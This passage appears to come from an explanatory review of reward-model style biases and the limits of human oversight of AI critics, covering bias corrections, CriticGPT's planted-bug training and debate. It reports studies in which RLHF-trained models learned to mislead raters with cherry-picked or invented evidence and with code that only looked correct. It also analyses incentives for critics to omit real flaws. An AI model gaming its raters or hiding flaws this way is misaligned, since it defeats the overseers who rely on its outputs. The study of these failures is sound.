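The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for length from the reward. A more flexible one uses regression to estimate how much reward a text of a given length usually gets, and subtracts that. Shinoda and colleagues tested both on RM-Bench, a benchmark with an Easy part, where the better answer also has the richer style, and a Hard part, where it has the plainer one. These are the accuracies for FsfairX:

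| Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Editing neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Length regression gained 30 points on the Hard part and lost 29 on the Easy part, so it mostly replaced one bias with its opposite. The last row shows Shinoda and colleagues' own method, which finds neurons whose activity varies with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the question, and sets their activity to its median value. This avoids the trade-off, but here it did not correct the original bias. On a second reward model, it raised accuracy on the Hard part from 45.7% to 47.6%.

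Developers can also add counterfactual pairs to the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the other answer as the winner. Further training on these pairs reduced reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The largest improvements were on vagueness and jargon, and performance on a general benchmark barely changed. Disagreement rose for lists (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%), because the models had not been overrating these features. Since the added feature always appears in the losing answer, a reward model can fit the new pairs by penalizing that feature everywhere, including where people value it.

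Other methods change how a trained reward model computes its score. Fein and colleagues represent a bias as a direction in the model's internal activations, found by subtracting the average activation for texts without the feature from the average for texts with it. If h is the activation for a new text and p is this direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected activation is

h − (p · h) p.

Removing the corresponding directions reduced biases related to length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed between 69% and 70%. It didn't work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right, the five reward models favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to favor a user's answer when it was right.

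*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) edits only the final layer, which turns the activations into a score. It learns a correction for each of seven features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. For a new dataset, it uses the texts and their scores to pick the corrections that matter most, without human preference labels.

Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers to test for style bias. In each pair, people preferred the shorter answer, and the other is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much formatting. Five reward models chose the human favorite only 32.8% of the time on average. After editing, they chose it 50.8% of the time.

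That is a large gain, but it only brings the average to about chance, and three of the five models stayed below 50%. The preferred answer in this test is always the shorter one, so a reward model that always chose the shorter text would score 100%. A higher score may therefore mean that the model has become neutral about style, or that it now favors shorter answers. Scores on the study's other two benchmarks also rose, by 8.3 and 6.9 points, which makes it less likely that a preference for shorter answers explains the whole gain.

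### When one bias replaces another

All of these corrections target features that someone has already identified. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) argues that removing one feature from the reward leaves the pressure to exploit the others. Style features correlate with quality and with one another, so when length no longer increases the reward, training can increase it by making responses more confident or flattering.

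They tested this by training a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO and a length penalty:

reward = reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and its sycophancy didn't change significantly.

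Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. It is less certain that optimization pressure shifted from length to confidence, because shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning and qualifications, which could lower accuracy by itself. Either way, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the correction a success.

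Lamparth and colleagues also explain why ordinary tests can miss this. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of texts, but training produces new texts with different features. They prove that no score computed on the fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every text in it is known. To show this, they construct four cases that differ only in the language model from which training starts. All four have identical test results but different outcomes after training.

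Their retest of the length regression shows a similar gap in practice. Across a whole set of answers, the regression cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favored shorter texts, and in three of them length influenced the reward more than before the correction. The second result matters more for training because GRPO compares texts written for the same prompt.

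They propose testing what the corrected reward produces. A developer trains a model with it, or uses it to pick the best of many samples, then measures true quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy, ideally with at least two different starting models. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reported all the evidence needed. This test can rule out substitution only among the features the developer measures, and measuring true quality on open-ended tasks again requires a judgment.

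Liu and colleagues trained each of two language models with both the original and the edited version of a reward model. The edited version made both models less verbose and less sycophantic. Quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10 for one model and was almost unchanged for the other. Correcting several features together may therefore avoid some substitution. But their main results don't include confidence, the feature that rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, and the quality scores come from another language model, which may have style biases of its own.

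### Style bias in critiques

All the measurements above concern ratings of answers. McAleese and colleagues warn that style also affects which critiques raters prefer, but the size of the effect may differ from that for answers. The discussion below extends the findings on answers to critiques, and testing this extension would require controlled pairs of critiques.

Take the function that should open files only inside "/safedir". One critique states in a single line that the check also admits "/safedir_old". Another begins with the heading "Critical resource-management vulnerability" and explains over three paragraphs that the function must close the file before returning it. The second is wrong, because the user asked for an open file, but it sounds more thorough, more severe and more expert. Each of these impressions can also be deserved:

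| A critique sounds | Because of | This is deserved when | A test that keeps the content fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Many comments, headings, a long summary | The comments report different real flaws | State the same flaws at two lengths |
| Severe | Words such as "critical" and "vulnerability" | The flaw could do serious harm | Not fully possible, since severity is itself a claim |
| Expert | Technical terms, names of standards | The terms identify the flaw more precisely | Explain the same flaw in plain words |
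| Certain | Flat statements without "may" or "if" | The evidence supports the claim | Not fully possible, since a hedge is also a claim |

Length is even harder to correct for in critiques than in answers. Longer critiques tend to catch more real flaws but also invent more, so a length penalty would discourage useful comments along with false ones. Style bias can also distort settings meant to control this tradeoff, such as the length modifier in CriticGPT's search procedure. If the reward model already adds 0.1 per comment for looking thorough, setting the modifier to 0.2 brings the total bonus to 0.3 per comment.

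Reward models could also overrate vague complaints in critiques, as they overrate vagueness in answers. "The error handling could be more robust" applies to almost any program and is hard to prove false. If reward models do favor such remarks, a critic could learn to fill its critiques with them, which would look comprehensive but give the actor nothing to fix.

The bias against hedging may do the most damage. A programmer deciding whether to investigate a critic's comment needs to know how likely it is to be right, and "this may fail if the folder contains symbolic links" conveys that better than a flat claim. A reward model that penalizes such hedges teaches the critic to present guesses as facts. A length penalty might make this worse, since qualifications are among the easiest words to cut.

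Raters rely less on style when they have something specific to look for, such as a planted error. When they don't, developers can still test for style bias by rewriting a critique in several styles and checking whether its ratings change. Stable ratings don't prove that the critique is correct, because raters may believe the same false claim in every version.

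## Claims and omissions that human raters cannot check

A rater can ignore style entirely and still reward a false critique, simply because the rater doesn't know enough to see that it is false. Training critics on human judgment relies on an argument with three steps:

1. A flaw is easier to check once someone has pointed it out than it is to find.
2. Raters can therefore tell true critiques from false ones.
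3. Rewarding the critiques that raters approve of therefore rewards true critiques.

A critique plausibly makes an answer much easier to check, because it narrows the search from the whole answer to one passage. But checking that passage can still be too hard for a particular rater. Raters who judge most critiques correctly today may also do worse once a critic has trained on their approval, because training favors whatever they approve of, including critiques they approve by mistake.

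### Three critiques to check

Suppose an actor writes a Python program that adds up sales by region with pandas, a data library. One critique is that pandas drops every row whose region is missing, so the regional totals won't add up to the overall total. Another is that a single missing sale will make its whole region's total come out as missing. The first is true, but the second is false because pandas normally skips missing values when it adds. A rater who can run code can test both in a minute or two. But both critiques sound equally technical, so a rater who can't run code and doesn't know pandas has no way to choose between them.

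Raters may have no quick way to check a statistical objection. Suppose a research report estimates how much flexible working hours reduce staff turnover, using a model that controls for job satisfaction. A critic objects that flexible hours may keep people in their jobs by making them more satisfied, so controlling for satisfaction hides part of the effect. The objection is correct if the report is meant to estimate the total effect of flexible hours. But many people have learned that careful studies control for as much as possible, and a rater who believes this may reject the objection and prefer a critique that recommends more controls. Pointing to the exact sentence doesn't help, because the rater doesn't know enough statistics to judge the objection. Asking several raters with the same training wouldn't help either, since they would probably all make the same mistake.

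It is unclear what a correct judgment of literary quality would be. A critique of a short story might object that the last paragraph explains a reconciliation that the scene has already made clear. Any rater can check that the paragraph does this, but whether it is a flaw depends on the story's readers and on taste. A critic trained on how many raters agree with such objections learns what those raters like. That may be good enough for a writing assistant whose users have similar tastes.

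Pointing out the flaw made it easier to judge in all three cases. But this reliably let raters tell a true critique from a false one only for the library bug, and only if they could run code.

### When training targets the raters' mistakes

Raters could be right most of the time and still provide a poor reward. Suppose they approve 90% of a critic's true claims. Three quarters of its false claims are easy to reject and win approval only 10% of the time, but the remaining quarter are obscure and win it 90% of the time. Raters then approve 30% of all false claims:

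0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30.

A developer who measured approval rates before training would be reassured to see that raters approve 90% of true claims and only 30% of false ones. But training makes obscure false claims more common, because they receive more reward than false claims that raters can catch. Once all the false claims are obscure, raters approve 90% of them as well, and the critic gets no more reward for true claims than for false ones.

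In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether something similar happens with answers. They compared human judgments of a model's output before and after RLHF on tasks with known solutions.

In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, who had 3 minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, 10 students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and raters earned more money for correct judgments.

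The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a task-specific reward model, which had learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments for similar questions, or a general one, which had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

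| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After RLHF, the models were correct only slightly more often, but people approved of their outputs more often and judged them less accurately. The raters with a 58.5% error rate did worse than random guessing between two answers, which would be wrong about 50% of the time.

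The raters' comments help explain this. The question-answering models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people look for. Its incorrect programs could still pass the raters' own tests.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. But it did no better than chance on the models in their own study, which nobody had trained to mislead.

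These figures are a poor guide to how often raters err today. The models were from 2023 and had about 7 billion parameters, and raters had 3 minutes for a passage that most people would need 15 minutes to read. The programming model was also trained only on a reward that imitated how people test programs, not on human ratings. The imitation was fairly good, with a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between raters. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a reward misses the same errors as the people who check the result.

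The question-answering outputs resembled critiques in that each was a short argument about a long text that the rater had no time to read in full. A critic trained on hurried raters' judgments could learn the same habits, such as quoting the one sentence of an essay that makes its complaint look right.

### Why omissions are harder than false claims

Omissions are harder for raters to catch than false claims, which a suspicious rater can look up. If a critique of the sales program never mentions the dropped rows, a rater who doesn't know about them will see an accurate critique and have no reason to mark it down.

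People often miss serious flaws when nobody points them out. Geekweek's Polish news report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers assessed three medical papers without knowing that the researchers had inserted errors. The reviewers noticed 27% of the errors. A new preprint repeats the test with 15 language models, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because nobody had asked them to list every error and some may have stopped after finding one bad enough to reject the paper. But raters of critiques may also stop early, and then they can't tell what a critique has left out.

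This can make silence the better choice for a critic. Suppose that a severe flaw is real but hard to verify. The critic earns +1 if it reports the flaw and the rater believes it, and −1 if the rater takes it for a hallucinated problem. If the critic leaves the flaw out, it loses 1 only when the rater notices the flaw unaided. With v for the probability that the rater believes the report and q for the probability that the rater notices the flaw alone, reporting pays when

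v − (1 − v) > −q, which simplifies to v > (1 − q) / 2.

If q is 27%, as in the 2008 study, the critic should report the flaw only when the rater has at least a 37% chance of believing the report. A rater who believes only 30% of such reports would therefore teach the critic not to report a severe flaw. If the rater already knows about the flaw, q is 100% and the critic always does better by reporting it.

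Showing raters several critiques at once helps, because one critique can reveal what another leaves out. McAleese and colleagues' raters saw four at a time. But if each critique has only a 5% chance of mentioning a flaw, the chance that at least one of four mentions it is

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19%.

In the other 81% of cases, all four critiques omit the flaw. Even a rater who notices it can't teach the critic about it, because DPO and GRPO learn only from differences between critiques of the same answer. Marking all four down for the omission wouldn't change those differences. To train the critic to report the flaw, the developer would have to add a critique that does.

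### What raters knew and what they added

The people who rated and wrote critiques for CriticGPT had better conditions than Wen and colleagues' raters. According to McAleese and colleagues, the CriticGPT group reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run code and consult reference manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. More experienced colleagues reviewed a sample of their rating work.

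The contractors still missed many bugs that the models caught. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The contractors could decline tasks but declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English. They evidently took on many tasks that required knowledge they didn't have. People don't always know when they lack the knowledge to judge something, so an option to decline won't filter out all uninformed ratings.

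A critic can supply some of this knowledge. To see how much, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a critique that CriticGPT had already written and let them edit it. On bugs that people had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers, the result depends on what the team is compared with:

- Compared with people working alone, the teams wrote much more comprehensive critiques. Raters preferred the team's critique 60.4% of the time. The teams also included more nitpicks and hallucinated problems than people alone.
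- Compared with CriticGPT alone, the teams included fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems, but their critiques were no more comprehensive.

The contractors' edits may explain both results. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they filtered out false claims fairly well but did little about what the critic had missed. They might have added more if they had reviewed the code before seeing the critique, though this would take more of their time.

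CriticGPT also helped people reconsider answers they had already accepted. It reviewed a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

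This supports the idea that flaws are easier to check than to find, but less strongly than the two percentages suggest. The 24% is for answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, so it would probably have been above 6% even without critiques. There was also no independent record of which answers were flawed, so some contractors may have believed an incorrect critique.

### The competition-code experiment

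McAleese and colleagues mostly assumed that people who catch more problems also judge answers better, but they tested this directly on competitive programming problems, where a test suite shows which solutions work. They sampled many solutions from ChatGPT and paired ones that passed the tests with ones that failed. A contractor then read critiques of both solutions in a pair and had 20 minutes to say which was correct, without running the code.

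People were slightly more accurate with the critiques, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder.

The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation. They had to sample many solutions to get pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, but the critic wrote only one critique of each solution and couldn't find the bugs. If the critic misses the bug, the contractor has to find it without help, and if the critic reports a nonexistent problem in the working solution, the choice could become harder.

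The critic was an early GPT-4-sized model without the search procedure that later made CriticGPT more comprehensive, so today's models might well get a different result. The experiment still shows that, although checking a flaw is easier than finding one, this helps only if someone has found the flaw. It also shows why developers shouldn't measure a critic only by whether people like its critiques. The test suite showed definitively that people didn't make better decisions.

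### AI reviews of scholarly papers

Reviews of scholarly papers resemble critiques of open-ended answers. A good review has to find the serious flaws in a long text, and few people know enough to check everything in it. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI and human reviews of papers submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays scholars to review drafts before journal submission. Authors rate the service's reviews highly.

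The comparison covered 134 human reviews of 124 papers. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 judged which review was better. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall in 100% of pairs, Inside Higher Ed reports. Three former editors of leading journals ranked 10 randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, which is 26 of 30 judgments if each editor ranked all ten. Even if those 30 judgments were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%, and judgments of the same ten papers are not independent.

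These judges clearly preferred the AI reviews, but that doesn't show the reviews were more accurate, because GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking from the reviews alone. Musgrave, a political scientist, objects that the judges did not have the papers, so the comparison tested the form of the reviews and not their scholarship. That goes a little too far, since a reader can often tell from a review alone whether its advice is specific and coherent. But if one review reports a fatal problem with a paper's sample and the other praises the sample, a judge without the paper can't know which is right, or whether both missed a worse problem.

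King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether judges preferred the AI reviews for their style, although Musgrave also complains that the study never tested this. The test is useful, but changing a review's style doesn't correct its false claims or point out the flaws it failed to mention.

King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. They report that the AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This is more relevant to the reviews' accuracy than the win rates are, and it counts against the idea that the AI won by inventing impressive objections. How much weight this evidence deserves depends on how independent and expert the checker was. A checker can tell from the manuscript whether it reports a sample size, for example, but not whether a statistical objection is valid.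 Checking claims also doesn't reveal omissions, because a review that makes only a few safe points could have no incorrect claims.

Some critics doubt that the human judges had the expertise to evaluate the reviews. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, summarizes their objections that a language model generated the criteria for comparing the reviews and that the judges may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. An experienced editor knows what a useful review looks like, but may not know whether a reviewer's objection to an unfamiliar method is correct. Erz nevertheless credits the study with many robustness checks and considers language models excellent reviewers.

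People who know the papers give more mixed assessments. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, the organizers added an AI review to the human reviews of every paper sent for full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. Reviewers said that the AI reviews raised points a person would have had difficulty catching, but missed points a person would probably have caught. The reviewers could notice these omissions because they had read the papers themselves.

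The AAAI respondents knew which reviews came from an AI, and this may have influenced their ratings. The two studies also used different systems. Still, the contrast suggests that developers who want raters to judge what a critique has missed should have them study the answer before they read the critique.

None of this shows that the human reviews were better. The 100% win rate is strong evidence that GPT-5.5 consistently preferred the AI reviews, which may well have also been more accurate and complete. Testing that would require a list of each paper's real flaws, compiled by specialists who hadn't seen the reviews. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, which was the purpose of the reviews.

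### Asking for evidence and expertise

The simplest remedy is to require evidence, for example by making the critic quote the passage it objects to and add something the rater can check, such as a line from the documentation or a small example that fails. For the sales program, three rows of data with one missing region would be enough. The rater could then judge the objection from the program's output without knowing the library.

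This remedy stops working when the rater can't tell whether the evidence supports the claim. A program can check that a quotation is genuine, but not that it is representative. Wen and colleagues' models learned to cherry-pick evidence as well as invent it. Even if the critic in the statistical example quoted a textbook on control variables, the rater would still have to decide whether the passage applies to the report being critiqued.

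A strict requirement to quote each flaw can also cause omissions. McAleese and colleagues note that complex bugs can be spread across many lines and may be hard to localize or explain. If a critic earns reward only for flaws it can attach to a short quotation, training gives it little incentive to report an essay's missing counterargument or a plot that never resolves. The critic can sometimes quote the task instead, such as an instruction to consider both sides. But quotations don't help raters find flaws that the critique fails to mention.

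Expert raters help with the claims that ordinary raters cannot check. A statistician would recognize the objection about job satisfaction, and might also notice a flaw that every critique had missed. But experts are expensive, and a developer who trains on many kinds of task would need a different expert for each. Experts can also disagree or share a mistaken convention. An experienced editor's opinion of the short story's ending may be more useful than a random reader's, but it is still an opinion. At some point the developer has to accept the experts' judgment as the standard, because there is no one better to ask.

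Raters need time as much as they need expertise. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Large-scale training usually involves too many critiques to check each one this way. A developer could check a small random sample this way to estimate how often the regular raters are wrong. This would show whether errors increase during training, as they did in that study, but it would not correct the remaining ratings.

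### Checking critiques with another model

A second model can check critiques more cheaply than experts can. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs that DeepSeek released in November 2025, was trained this way. Its verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and grades the proof. If the reward depended only on the grade, the verifier could be rewarded for grading a bad proof correctly while citing problems that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the grade. The verifier's reward depends on both this judgment and the grade.

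The meta-verifier catches invented problems, but it judges only the problems that the verifier reports, so an analysis that reports too few could still look sound. The grade discourages omissions, because a verifier that misses a fatal error will usually grade the proof too high. Open-ended tasks have no equally reliable grade. A developer who copied only the meta-verifier would get a critic that makes fewer false claims, perhaps because it makes fewer claims overall.

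The meta-verifier also needs training, and DeepSeek started with mathematicians' judgments of the verifier's analyses. These experts can follow each step of a proof and usually agree on whether it is valid. A meta-verifier for essays would instead learn from raters judging whether a complaint about an essay is fair, which is the same judgment that was unreliable to begin with. It could apply their judgment consistently and to far more critiques, but it would also repeat their mistakes. If it came from the same model family as the critic, the two might also share false beliefs about pandas or statistics.

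One response is to have a model critique the critique, another model critique that, and so on until a person can judge the result. This is the idea behind recursive reward modeling, in which each trained model helps people evaluate the next one. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of this approach, and say they don't know when a further step would be appropriate or whether critique can be used effectively for it.

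Further steps help only if each one leaves the rater an easier question than the last. This may happen with the library bug, where the rater starts with a whole program, reads a critique about missing regions, then reads a reply that the data has no missing regions, which can be checked by looking at one column. It is less likely with matters of taste, where a critique of the critique just adds another opinion. Saunders and colleagues found that raters agreed no more often about critiques than about answers, so a further step does not necessarily make the judgment easier.

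### Debate

Debate gives each of two models a reason to expose flaws in the other's case, because they argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides who wins. The hope is that a false claim will be hard to defend against a well-informed opponent, even if the judge doesn't know the subject.

With the statistical objection, one model might argue that controlling for job satisfaction is a flaw, while the other defends the report. Both may accept that the control hides any effect that comes through satisfaction, because a model that denied this would be easy to refute. They would then disagree only about whether the report was meant to measure the total effect, which the rater can settle by reading its stated aim, without any statistics.

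The judge still has to decide the last point in dispute. If one debater defends a false claim about statistics well, a rater without the relevant knowledge may pick the wrong side. A test can settle a dispute about the pandas program, but a debate about the short story may end with good arguments for two different tastes.

McAleese and colleagues believe that a single critique may be much weaker than a longer exchange such as debate. They cite work in which judges became more accurate as the debating models became more persuasive. But they note that earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. The correct answers to those questions are in the stories, so the debaters can quote passages that support them. A critic of an essay or a piece of advice may have no such passage to quote.

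Debate is a more promising way to catch omissions than checking the critique's claims, because the opponent can win by naming a severe flaw that the critique left out. This works only if the opponent finds the flaw. If neither model knows that a pandas operation in the code drops rows, they can argue about variable names instead, and the rater will have no sign that the critique missed a flaw.

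## Rare severe errors and planted errors

A rater who doesn't know about a severe flaw can't tell that a critique has missed it. A capable actor also makes few severe errors, so most of its ordinary answers have none for a critique to find or miss.

As an illustration, suppose that 1% of an actor's answers contain a severe flaw. A critic catches 80% of these flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound answers. In 1,000 answers, it reports 8 of the 10 severe flaws and raises 99 false alarms, so only 8 of its 107 alarms are right, or about 7.5%. With p for the share of flawed answers, h for the share of flaws that the critic catches and f for its false-alarm rate, the general formula is

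P(flawed, given an alarm) = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f).

Catching every flaw would barely help, because only 10 of 109 alarms, or 9%, would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms to about 45%. If half of the answers were flawed, 89% of the original critic's alarms would be correct. A critic can therefore score well on a test set full of errors and still give users mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

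Rarity also limits what a critic can learn. Suppose raters compare two of this critic's critiques for each of the 1,000 answers. Only 10 comparisons involve a severely flawed answer, and a comparison teaches the critic to report the flaw only if exactly one of the two critiques reports it. The chance of that is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, so about 3 of the 1,000 comparisons can teach this, and only if the rater recognizes the flaw.

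The same data would include many more comparisons that penalize false alarms. On a sound answer, exactly one of the two critiques raises a false alarm in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, or about 178 comparisons. If raters recognize false alarms, the critic is rewarded for avoiding them more than fifty times as often as for finding severe flaws, so it could do well by reporting almost nothing.

Planting flaws gives a much better supply of flawed answers than collecting ones that raters have marked as bad, which contain only flaws that somebody noticed. At the same catch rate, about 320 of 1,000 comparisons on answers with a planted flaw would train the critic to report the flaw.

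### How contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues call planting errors "tampering". For most of CriticGPT's training data, the procedure went as follows:

1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT wrote and introduces a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it during a code review.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
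4. The same contractor ranks three model-written critiques together with the description from step 2, which serves as a "gold" critique.
5. A reward model learns to predict these overall rankings.
6. PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The check in step 3 is fairly lenient. A critic that catches a bug 90% of the time still has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of missing it at least once in three attempts. At a catch rate of 50%, the chance is 88%. The check therefore removes many trivial bugs but keeps bugs that the critic catches only some of the time, which are useful because they produce critiques worth comparing. The researchers didn't enforce the check strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the critic twice during data collection, so that contractors had to fool newer versions.

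The gold critique matters most when all three model critiques miss the bug, because it gives the reward model one critique that describes it.

When contractors ranked their own critiques against models' critiques, they typically rated their own higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally ranked a model's critique above their own. A reward model trained on these rankings could partly learn to favor critiques that read as if a contractor wrote them.

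CriticGPT's training data also included some unmodified answers. A critic that sees only flawed answers can learn to report a flaw every time, and even a balanced mixture teaches it too high a base rate when real flaws are rare. Suppose half of the training answers are flawed and the critic's probabilities are accurate on that data. When it gives a 90% probability that an answer is flawed, the odds are 9 to 1. If only 1% of real answers are flawed, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Developers have to correct for this before anyone relies on the critic's confidence.

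### What a known bug changes for the rater

Knowing about one bug in advance eases each of the four difficulties with unmodified answers, but it leaves part of each unsolved:

| Difficulty | What the known bug changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Style affects preferences | A polished critique that misses the bug has an obvious defect | Style can still decide between two critiques that both catch it |
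| Claims are hard to validate | The rater can check claims about the bug against its description | Claims about other problems are as hard to check as before |
| Omissions are hard to spot | The rater knows one flaw that the critique should report | The critique may leave out other flaws that nobody planted |
| Severe flaws are rare | Nearly every altered answer has a flaw worth reporting | The critic sees severe flaws far more often than it will in use |

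A contractor who planted the error in the "/safedir" function, by replacing a correct check that files are inside that directory with the faulty one, would know that a good critique must mention similarly named directories. A long critique about closing the file would no longer look thorough to them. But they might still believe the false claim that the function should close the file, and reward a critique that adds this claim to the correct point about directories.

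McAleese and colleagues found that two raters comparing the same pair of critiques often disagreed about which was better when the critiques were of low-rated code from ordinary use. Raters agreed significantly more often when the code had planted bugs and came with a description of each bug. The descriptions may not explain all of the improvement, because the two sets of code also differed in other ways, and the planted bugs were more severe on average.

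### What CriticGPT's results show

On natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues give a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%, or roughly 58% to 67% at 95% confidence. On planted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones in more than 80% of cases.

Each natural error in this test came from a ChatGPT answer that an earlier rater had scored low and criticized for a clear problem. The errors were therefore not a random sample, because a person had already found every one of them. These bugs were less severe than the planted ones, and people found them easier to catch. The 63% measures how CriticGPT does on natural bugs that people can find, and is much weaker evidence of how it does on bugs that people miss.

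The researchers also trained critics of several sizes. By extending the trend for ChatGPT, they estimated that ordinary training would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT at catching planted bugs, even when CriticGPT doesn't use its search procedure. They call the estimate naive, and it applies to the kind of bug that CriticGPT was trained on.

The production version of ChatGPT had much more training than CriticGPT, so a fairer comparison used a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on natural bugs, even without search. This is good evidence that its training carried over from mostly planted bugs to natural ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting, because only CriticGPT was trained to write critiques.

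To isolate the effect of planting bugs, the researchers trained critics only on comparisons for unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model. This is the most direct evidence for planting errors, but it comes only from automated evaluations, in which GPT-4 replaced the human raters. Since most of the original data involved planted bugs, the critics trained without them may also have had much less training data. A comparison that used human raters and equal amounts of data would give stronger evidence.

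CriticGPT's results on "flawless" ChatGPT answers are relevant to the base rate of errors. Contractors substantially lowered the rating of 24% of the answers CriticGPT flagged, compared with 6% of those they re-rated without critiques.

If we treat 6% as the true share of bad answers, a flag from CriticGPT raised the odds that an answer was bad from 6:94 to 24:76. This means CriticGPT was about five times as likely to flag a bad answer as a good one, assuming that contractors judged equally well with and without a critique. Most of these tasks weren't code, so training on planted bugs seems to have taught CriticGPT something about finding flaws in other kinds of answer.

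When McAleese and colleagues prioritized critiques with high reward-model scores, contractors found more real problems and fewer hallucinated ones. When flaws are rare, this kind of ranking may help more than catching a larger share of them, because people can check only a small share of the critiques.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

People can plant only errors they understand. A contractor who knows that pandas drops rows with a missing region can plant that bug, so no later rater has to discover it unaided. But if none of the contractors knows about this behavior, the training data will probably never contain the bug.

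CriticGPT learned from the contractors' choices of which bugs to plant as well as from their knowledge. Compared with ChatGPT, it did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. This is a serious problem for a critic of open-ended work, because training on planted errors can raise the measured catch rate while teaching the critic to ignore real flaws that contractors tend not to plant.

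An edit might also leave traces, such as a variable name that doesn't match the surrounding code. A critic could then find the edit without understanding the bug. The researchers tested for this by training discriminators to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, so the edits left no obvious traces. But larger models did steadily better, and the test can't show whether they understood bugs better or noticed fainter traces.

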